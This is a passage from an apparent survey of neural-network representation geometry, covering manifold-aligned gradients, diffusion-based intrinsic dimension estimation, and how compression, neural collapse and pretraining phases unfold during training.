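Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of heat maps and asked which was more structured. In 600 comparisons, people chose the map with the larger tangent share 315 times and the other map 143 times, although the average shares were only 0.38 and 0.32. This supports the part of the hypothesis about structure, but it is weak evidence about explanation because, as they point out, even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, and such a vector is unrelated to the classifier.

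### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explained the effect of adversarial training. Let g be the gradient at an image, and add small random noise u with variance σ² in each pixel. The output changes by about g·u, whose mean square is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the noise normal to the manifold, the mean square becomes σ²‖g_normal‖². The fraction of ‖g‖² that is normal to the manifold therefore equals the fraction of the network's mean squared response to noise that comes from leaving the manifold. For small noise, having a gradient aligned with the manifold is the same property as being robust off the manifold.

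It is less clear why training for robustness should favour the manifold, because the usual methods penalise sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that only sensitivity along the manifold is useful for fitting the labels. The example with x₂ = 0 shows how this works. Let the correct label be x₁, with variance 1, and fit f = ax₁ + cx₂ by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the squared gradient:

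(a − 1)² + λ(a² + c²).

The error does not depend on c, so any positive λ makes the best c zero. The best a is 1/(1 + λ). A mild penalty of λ = 0.1 leaves a at 0.91, while λ = 10 reduces it to 0.09 and makes the predictions very inaccurate.

Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed when they moved images along the manifold or off it. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As they strengthened the robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure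 at intermediate strengths. The theory does not explain why this transition is gradual in real networks, even though c disappears at once in the linear example. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for trained networks.

Srinivas and colleagues also separate the data manifold from what they call the *signal manifold*, which includes only the variation relevant to the label. In photographs of cats and dogs, changing the background is a move along the data manifold. But if backgrounds are unrelated to the label, the best possible classifier does not use them, and its gradient lies only along changes to the animal. To test this, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training greatly increased the difference. Even a perfectly aligned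 gradient therefore omits the parts of the data manifold that are irrelevant to the task.

### Diffusion models and the normal directions

To find the data manifold itself, we need a model whose training depends on what happens just outside it. A diffusion model learns from data with added noise, and its task is to work out which way to move to make a noisy input more likely. Its output is an estimate of the *score*,

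s(x) = ∇ log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the noisy data. The score is a gradient, but it is the network's output, so computing it does not require differentiating the network.

If data lie on the line x₂ = 0 and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the density falls off on either side of the line like exp(−x₂²/2σ²), so the second coordinate of the score is −x₂/σ². With σ = 0.01, a point 0.01 above the line has a score of −100 in that coordinate, pointing back to the line. The first coordinate depends only on how the density changes along the line, and might be about 1. As the noise shrinks, the part of the score that points back to the manifold grows without limit, and the part along the manifold becomes negligible in comparison.

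Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved this for curved manifolds and used it to estimate dimension:

1. Choose a data point in a space with D coordinates.
2. Make 4D copies of it, each with a little random noise.
3. Compute the score at each copy, and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the scores vary in each of D perpendicular directions.
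5. Find the largest drop in the sorted singular values. The values before the drop belong to normal directions and those after it to tangent directions, so the number after the drop is the estimated dimension.

For the circle in 100 dimensions, this should give 99 large singular values and one small one. Stanczuk and colleagues tested the method on several data sets in 100 dimensions:

| Data | True dimension | Estimate |
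|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 |
| Curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate spheres | 10 and 30 | 10 and 31 |

The result for the 50-dimensional sphere is especially encouraging, because estimates based on neighbour distances are usually far too low at that dimension. A PCA-based method estimated 98 dimensions for the curve, which winds through nearly all the available dimensions. The estimate for the two spheres is also not an average of their dimensions, which would be wrong for both.

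### Cheaper estimates and later tests

The procedure is too expensive for large images. A picture with a million coordinates would need four million score vectors. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a shortcut. On a k-dimensional manifold, the amount of data within σ of a point is roughly proportional to σᵏ. Noise of size σ spreads it over a volume proportional to σᴰ, so the density at the point is proportional to σ^(k−D). Plotting the logarithm of the density against the logarithm of σ therefore gives a slope of k − D. In the simplest kind of diffusion model, this slope has a formula in terms of the score, which gives

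k ≈ D + σ²(Σ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ + ‖s‖²).

For a point on the line x₂ = 0, ∂s₂/∂x₂ is −1/σ² and the other terms are negligible, so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. In general, each normal direction subtracts one from D. A few random measurements are enough to estimate the sum, so Kamkari and colleagues could apply the method to Stable Diffusion, a large image generator.

On artificial data, the method's estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods when the diffusion model was a fully connected network. On photographs, the estimates changed with the type of network, which should not happen if they measured only the data. They still ranked images sensibly, since images with higher estimates tended to have larger compressed files. The method is therefore more useful for comparing the complexity of images than for counting their variables.

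The loss of a diffusion model also gives an estimate of the manifold's dimension, k. Suppose a network predicts the noise added to a data point, with variance 1 in each direction after rescaling. The network can infer the noise in the normal directions from the point's distance from the manifold. Noise in the tangent directions moves the point to another plausible place on the manifold, so the network cannot detect it, and each tangent direction adds about 1 to the squared error. The total error is then roughly k. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) derives this relation and illustrates it with a 128-dimensional manifold in 256 dimensions.

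Robot arms provide a test with known answers, because geometry determines how many ways the joints can move while the hand meets a given constraint. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) compared estimators on 14 combinations of arm and constraint. Estimators based on neighbours were correct only for the lower dimensions, and their errors grew with the dimension. The rule of looking for the largest drop between singular values failed when the constraint left only isolated solutions, because the true dimension is then zero and all the singular values are large. Only a version that allowed a drop after the last singular value gave the right answer.

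*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) changes the rule differently, using the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values instead of the largest difference. It reports that the score-based method handles noise better than local PCA and the MLE, and is competitive with them on clean data.

The noise level σ is the hardest choice. If it is too large, the manifold bends within the noisy region and the normal directions no longer agree. If it is too small, the finite size of the training set becomes a problem. At very low noise, an exact score for 10,000 training images would point back to the nearest training image from every direction, and the estimated dimension would be zero. The method therefore depends on the network filling in the gaps between its training examples. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes the intermediate case, using a diffusion model trained on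 a seven-dimensional flat manifold in 30 dimensions. With enough data, the singular values gave the right dimension. With less data, they gave the right dimension at first but lost some of the dimensions as the noise decreased, because the model had begun to memorise. An estimate is more believable if it stays the same over a range of noise levels.

The theorem also assumes that the manifold is smooth and that the density is positive everywhere on it, as *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) notes when applying the method to galaxy images. Nobody can check these assumptions directly for real images.

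### Which gradient answers which question

| Question | What to compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which input directions change the output most? | AGOP of the network | Directions in which the data never vary can dominate |
| Which natural variations change the output? | AGOP after projecting each gradient onto the tangent space | The estimated tangent space may be wrong |
| Which directions does the first layer respond to? | WᵀW | Later layers may ignore some of them |
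| Which directions does a task depend on, when labels are few? | AGOP of a kernel regression fit | Directions that appear only in complicated terms are missing |
| How many dimensions do the data have near a point? | Scores from a diffusion model | The answer depends on the noise level and on memorisation |

Whether to project the gradients depends on the purpose. For the functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ on data with x₂ = 0, projection gives (1, 0) for both, which correctly explains their behaviour on those data. But if a faulty sensor reports x₂ = 0.1, the second function's output changes by 10, and only the unprojected gradient, (1, 100), shows this sensitivity.

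## Watching compression form during training

Most of the measurements so far describe a finished network. Repeating them on checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals during training, shows when compression appeared and how the loss was changing at the time. For very simple tasks, theory predicts the whole course of the compression. It predicts that a network can compress before its loss begins to fall, and that it can fit its training data without compressing anything.

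### One relevant direction

In the *stripe model*, Paccolat and colleagues drew points from a normal distribution in d dimensions and labelled them using only their first coordinate, x₁. The label is −1 if x₁ lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons and multiplied its output by a constant α. A small α has the same effect as small starting weights, because the weights must grow a lot before the output can fit the labels.

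While the output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes a neuron's weights in proportion to

β · (average of y·x over the examples that activate the neuron),

where y is the label and β is the neuron's output weight. Take a neuron whose weights already point mainly along x₁. Both the label and the neuron's activity then depend only on x₁, so with infinite data the average for every other coordinate would be zero. With p examples, chance leaves an average of about 1/√p. All the weights grow exponentially at the same rate, but the irrelevant ones get a push about √p times weaker. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights therefore levels off at around √p, which is about 100 for p = 10,000, apart from a constant factor. Chance correlations in the training set are all that stops the compression.

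Training goes through three phases:

- *Compressing.* The output is small, every example counts equally, and the neurons line up with x₁.
- *Fitting.* Examples that the network already classifies with enough confidence stop contributing. The neurons move along x₁ to place the boundaries between stripes, and the ratio stays near √p.
- *Overfitting.* Only a handful of examples still contribute, so their peculiarities dominate the updates. In the simulations, this hardly changed the ratio.

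The loss in these experiments is max(0, 1 − yF), where F is the output. It stays near 1 for most of the compressing phase because F is near zero. Most of the compression has already happened by the time the loss begins to fall, so checkpoints saved only from then on would miss it.

The compressing phase lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α), while the ratio takes a time proportional to log p to reach its limit. If α is too large for the size of the data set, fitting begins before compression is complete. In lazy training, where α is very large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels and the ratio stays at 1.

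### What the compression is worth

In lazy training on the stripe model, the test error falls as p^(−d/(3d−2)), or p^−0.36 for d = 10. Paccolat and colleagues had shown earlier that shrinking the irrelevant coordinates by a factor Λ before this kind of training multiplies the error by

Λ^(−2(d−1)/(3d−2)).

If feature learning amounts to shrinking by a factor of Λ = √p, it multiplies the error by a further p^−0.32, so the error falls as p^−0.68. With 100 times more data, lazy training therefore cuts the error about 5-fold and feature learning about 23-fold.

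This calculation assumes that compression is the main benefit of feature learning. To check this, the researchers shrank the irrelevant coordinates by hand and gave the altered data to a lazy learner. Its error closely matched that of feature learning, which is good evidence for the assumption because the lazy learner had no other way to adapt.

Feature learning does not always help. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) found that fully connected networks learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions but can do badly when the irrelevant changes are nonlinear, such as rotations or smooth deformations of an image. In those cases, a lazy method may work better.

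### The tangent kernel

In real tasks nobody knows in advance which directions are irrelevant, so we cannot simply compare the two sets of weights. Paccolat and colleagues instead followed the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK),

Θ(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z),

where the gradients are with respect to all the network's weights. It measures how much a small training step on example z changes the output at x. In lazy training the NTK keeps its starting form, which for a fully connected network treats all input directions alike. In feature learning on the stripe model, it comes to depend mainly on x₁ and keeps only a simple linear dependence on the other coordinates.

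We can detect this change without knowing x₁ by computing Θ for every pair of training examples and finding the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns one number to each example, and gradient descent learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues fastest. Before training, the top ten eigenvectors contained almost no information about the labels. After training, the first eigenvector alone accounted for most of the labels' overlap with the top ten.

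The researchers repeated the analysis on a 16-layer convolutional network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. The eigenvectors changed in much the same way, although the second one also mattered. The error fell roughly as p^−0.5 with feature learning and p^−0.3 with the starting kernel, so 100 times more data would cut it 10-fold and 4-fold, respectively. They also froze the NTK at the end of training and used it to learn from a fresh set of examples. It did as well as the network, so the frozen kernel had captured the benefit of feature learning. The resemblance to the stripe model suggests that the MNIST network also compresses irrelevant directions, but other changes could also align the kernel with the labels.

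In the same network's last hidden layer, the digits lay close to a single curve in the plane of the top two principal components. An estimate from neighbour distances gave a dimension of about 6, possibly because the curve has some thickness.

A lazily trained network can reach zero training loss with the same neural tangent kernel (NTK) at every checkpoint. So a falling loss is not evidence of compression, and a network can be learning even when its compression curve is flat.

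### Low-rank weight gradients

Individual weight updates can also reveal a small number of preferred directions. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient for the weights of neuron j is proportional to

aⱼ · Σ rᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where aⱼ is the neuron's output weight and rᵢ is the error on example i. If the slope σ′ were the same everywhere, every neuron's gradient would be a multiple of one vector, Σ rᵢxᵢ. The matrix of all the gradients would then have rank one, and a training step would move all the neurons along the same line.

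Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, showed that the gradient matrix is close to rank two when the slope varies and the data vary much more in one direction than in the others. One part of the matrix points along the error-weighted sum of the inputs, and the other along the direction of largest variance in the data. For n examples, the second part becomes noticeable when the standard deviation along that direction is about n^¼ times that of the other directions, and dominates at about n^½ times. With 10,000 examples these factors are 10 and 100, although the theorem concerns very large data sets and gives no sharp thresholds.

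Other choices shift the balance as well:

| Change | Error-weighted part | Largest-variance part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU in place of a smooth activation function | weaker | stronger |
| Random noise added to the inputs | stronger | weaker |
| Penalty on the output's sensitivity to the weights | weaker | stronger |

On MNIST, the gradient mostly followed the direction of largest variance until the researchers added strong noise to the images. On CIFAR-10 images processed by a pretrained network, it followed the errors until they added a heavy sensitivity penalty.

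A low-rank update is therefore weak evidence that the network has found the directions its task depends on. In photographs, a network may move its weights along overall brightness only because brightness varies so much. This cannot happen in the stripe model, where all directions have the same variance. An easy check is to compare the gradient's leading direction with both the top principal component of the data and the error-weighted sum. Even the error-weighted sum can mislead, because it captures only linear relations. If the label depends on x₁², positive and negative values of x₁ cancel and the sum points in a random direction.

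In one experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, the leading direction switched during training from the error-weighted sum to the direction of largest variance. The loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change at the switch. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained on fewer examples than input coordinates, so it gives no reason to expect the same thresholds in a large model.

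### The information-bottleneck dispute

The first attempts to watch compression form during training used information theory. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer's activations carry about the input and about the label. They reported a short fitting phase, in which both rose, and then a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They argued that the randomness of training on small batches caused this loss, and that the loss explained why deep networks generalise well.

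*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) tested these claims and found that none holds in general. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that with ReLU instead, the same network compressed only in its last layer, which used another function that flattens at both ends. The 2019 journal version of the Saxe paper adds that the compression phase also appears when every step uses the whole training set, so randomness in the training steps cannot be the cause.

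The effect of tanh comes from how researchers measured information. They sorted each neuron's output into bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. Suppose a tanh neuron receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the bins are 0.5 wide. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91. They fall into four bins, so the bin carries 2 bits of information about the input. If training raises the weight to 1, the outputs become −0.995, −0.76, 0.76 and 0.995. These fall into only two bins, so the measured information drops to 1 bit. But the four outputs still differ, so a later layer could tell the inputs apart. With ReLU, a growing weight moves the positive outputs further apart.

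*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true information in such a tanh network cannot change. The original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and almost any choice of weights gives each of them a different activation. The information is therefore 12 bits in every layer at every step, and the measured curves approach 12 bits as the bins get smaller.

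Goldfeld and colleagues then added a little random noise to each hidden layer, which makes the mutual information between the input and that layer well defined. This information fell during training in some networks but not in others. In both cases it tracked how tightly the activations of each class clustered together, and so did the binned measure in networks without noise. The earlier experiments had therefore detected real clustering, but the researchers also found evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

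Networks can also compress without saturating activation functions like tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev et al., 2019) adjusted the measurement to the range of each layer's activations. Some ReLU networks then compressed and others did not, depending on their random starting weights, and compression sometimes came before fitting. The average over 50 starts showed no distinct phases. Three other activation functions that do not flatten at both ends did produce compression. A 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, calls the results inconsistent and cites work that equates the fall in information with geometric compression.

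The proposed order of events, fitting and then compression, turned out to be wrong. Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input matters for the task, networks do compress the irrelevant part, but they do so while fitting the data. In the stripe model, most of the compression comes even earlier.

### Neural collapse

Clustering becomes extreme if training continues long after a classifier has fitted its data. Papyan and colleagues described this *neural collapse* in 2020. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, concentrate on two of its properties:

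- All the training examples of a class end up at the same point in the last hidden layer. Researchers compare the variance within classes with the variance between class averages, and the ratio goes to zero.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, either are perpendicular or spread out as evenly as possible. In the evenly spread case, any two of K classes have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), which means an angle of 96 degrees for ten classes.

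Collapse also develops gradually across the layers. In ordinary networks trained from small weights, Beaglehole and colleagues found that multiplying by the weight matrices causes most of the reduction in variation within classes, and the nonlinear functions contribute less. They relate this to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix computed from input gradients. The weights often resemble this matrix.

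Neural collapse compresses representations much more drastically than a curved manifold does, because it shrinks each class to a point and removes any order among the classes. If the classes were the seven days of the week, full collapse would put every pair of days at the same angle, so the days would not form a ring.

Collapse on the training examples is also not enough to show that a network has learned a rule that generalises to new data. The usual theoretical explanation leaves out the inputs and lets the last layer's activations take any values that reduce the loss, so it would predict the same collapse if the labels were shuffled.

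### Phases of pretraining

Language models have far more classes than dimensions, since each possible next token is a class. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining. At each checkpoint they computed the effective number of directions, e^S, from the variances of the last token's activations. The loss fell steadily, but this number dropped sharply during the first steps, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again.

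During the expansion, the models' predictions became more similar to those made by looking up the last few words in the training text. This similarity levelled off as the contraction began. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose in both phases. Li and colleagues suggest that the models first memorise short phrases and later learn to use longer contexts.

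A small linear model reproduced the sequence. The contraction appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. The common classes separate first. The rare ones then have to share the existing directions, and the strongest direction grows fastest. e^S can therefore fall without any direction shrinking. For example, if the variances along two directions grow from 4 and 1 to 16 and 2, e^S drops from 1.65 to 1.42.

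Most of the information the one-billion-parameter Pythia model needs to answer SciQ questions is in directions with less variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, about what guessing would give. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9 percent. We therefore can't assume that training moves the important information into the highest-variance directions.

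Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, found a similar fall, rise and slow decline with a different measure. They recorded a model's next-token probabilities at every position in a text, counted the pairs of positions with similar probabilities, and estimated a dimension from how that count grows as the permitted difference increases. They attribute the initial fall to learning which word follows which, and the rise to learning longer dependencies. Li and colleagues instead link the expansion to short phrases, but the two accounts may be compatible, because the matching phrases in Li and colleagues' test were typically about four tokens long, which is longer than a pair of words. In small Pythia models, the dimension rose again late in training, as the models lost some of their ability to learn from context.

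Independent training runs in *Logic Before Language* (2026) also showed expansion followed by contraction, but the timing and degree varied between layers. Measuring only the last layer can therefore misdate changes in other layers. Models trained on formal logic before ordinary text ended up with a much lower effective number of directions.

### Fine-tuning and overfitting

Later training can raise or lower the effective number of directions. Li and colleagues tracked this measure in a Llama model with eight billion parameters through three further stages of training. Training on example answers raised it, as did training on people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After this last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The researchers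 link the drop in the number of directions to less varied answers.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models trained on time series, one starting from random weights and one already trained on language. On time series inputs, the effective rank of the first model's activations collapsed in nearly every layer, while the language model's fell moderately overall and rose in the middle layers. On text inputs, the language model's effective rank fell sharply, a sign that it was forgetting language, and measurements on time series alone would not have shown this drop.

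Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used local intrinsic dimension to monitor fine-tuning. They collected up to 60,000 token activations from the last layer, applied TwoNN to each token's 64 or 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the results. The clearest sign of overfitting came from a model that classified emotions in dialogue. Its mean dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. After the first pass, the loss rose strongly on new examples but kept falling on training examples. The dimension changed in the same way on both sets, so this sign of overfitting was visible without labels or held-out data.

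However, the model overfit only partially. It kept improving on rare emotions for about three passes while it got worse on common ones, so stopping training when the dimension was lowest would have prevented some useful learning.

Their other experiments fit the same pattern. Small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 197 from 10 to 50 percent of all possible sums. They fitted the training sums quickly, but some generalised to the rest only much later, which researchers call *grokking*. The mean dimension on the training sums rose at first in every run, then dropped in the runs that generalised, but not in those with 10 or 15 percent of the sums. The drop coincided with the improvement on new sums, so it was more useful for detecting generalisation than for predicting it. In a model that tracks what a user wants from a dialogue, the loss on new data was lowest after 7,500 batches, but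 the dimension kept falling until about 25,000, when accuracy stopped improving.

These results come from small models and a few tasks. TwoNN estimates are also not reliable counts of variables, so Ruppik and colleagues advise comparing a model's estimate only with its own starting value. The estimate can also rise while classes collapse, because shrinking a cluster evenly does not change it.

Whether training compresses a network's representations can also depend on the scale at which their dimension is measured. Recanatesi and colleagues found that training a ResNet lowered the small-scale dimension in the final layers but raised the large-scale dimension in every layer.

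### What a training curve can establish

Training curves are most useful as evidence of the order in which changes happen. If a network starts to generalise before it compresses, compression did not cause that first improvement. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can determine this order. Checkpoints need to be closest together early in training, because the stripe model finishes compressing while its loss is still nearly flat.

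Correlations within one training run are weak evidence, because almost everything about a network changes steadily as it trains. Its effective number of directions would correlate with its accuracy in history, its accuracy in chemistry, and how long it had trained. Differences between runs are more informative. In the grokking experiments, all the models trained for the same time and fitted their training data, but only those that generalised showed the drop in dimension.

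To find out whether compression affects the error, researchers have to change the compression and measure the error. Paccolat and colleagues did this by compressing the data themselves and giving it to a lazy learner. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on the pretraining phases of a large language model, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Like a layer profile, a dimension curve over training does not show which variables the network has kept. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) addresses this by training one sparse dictionary on several checkpoints. Each entry has a separate direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can see which features emerge, persist or vanish. They also estimate how much each feature affects the output. The dictionary can still split a curved manifold into pieces, so an entry that appears late may be a new piece of a manifold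 that had already formed.

When testing a claim about compression during training, it helps to use the same inputs at every checkpoint and to include some unrelated to the training task. Repeating the training from several random starts shows whether a phase is typical, and the phases of ReLU networks disappeared under this check. Shuffled labels are as useful a control here as for layer profiles, and a run with a large α shows how the same network behaves when its features hardly change.
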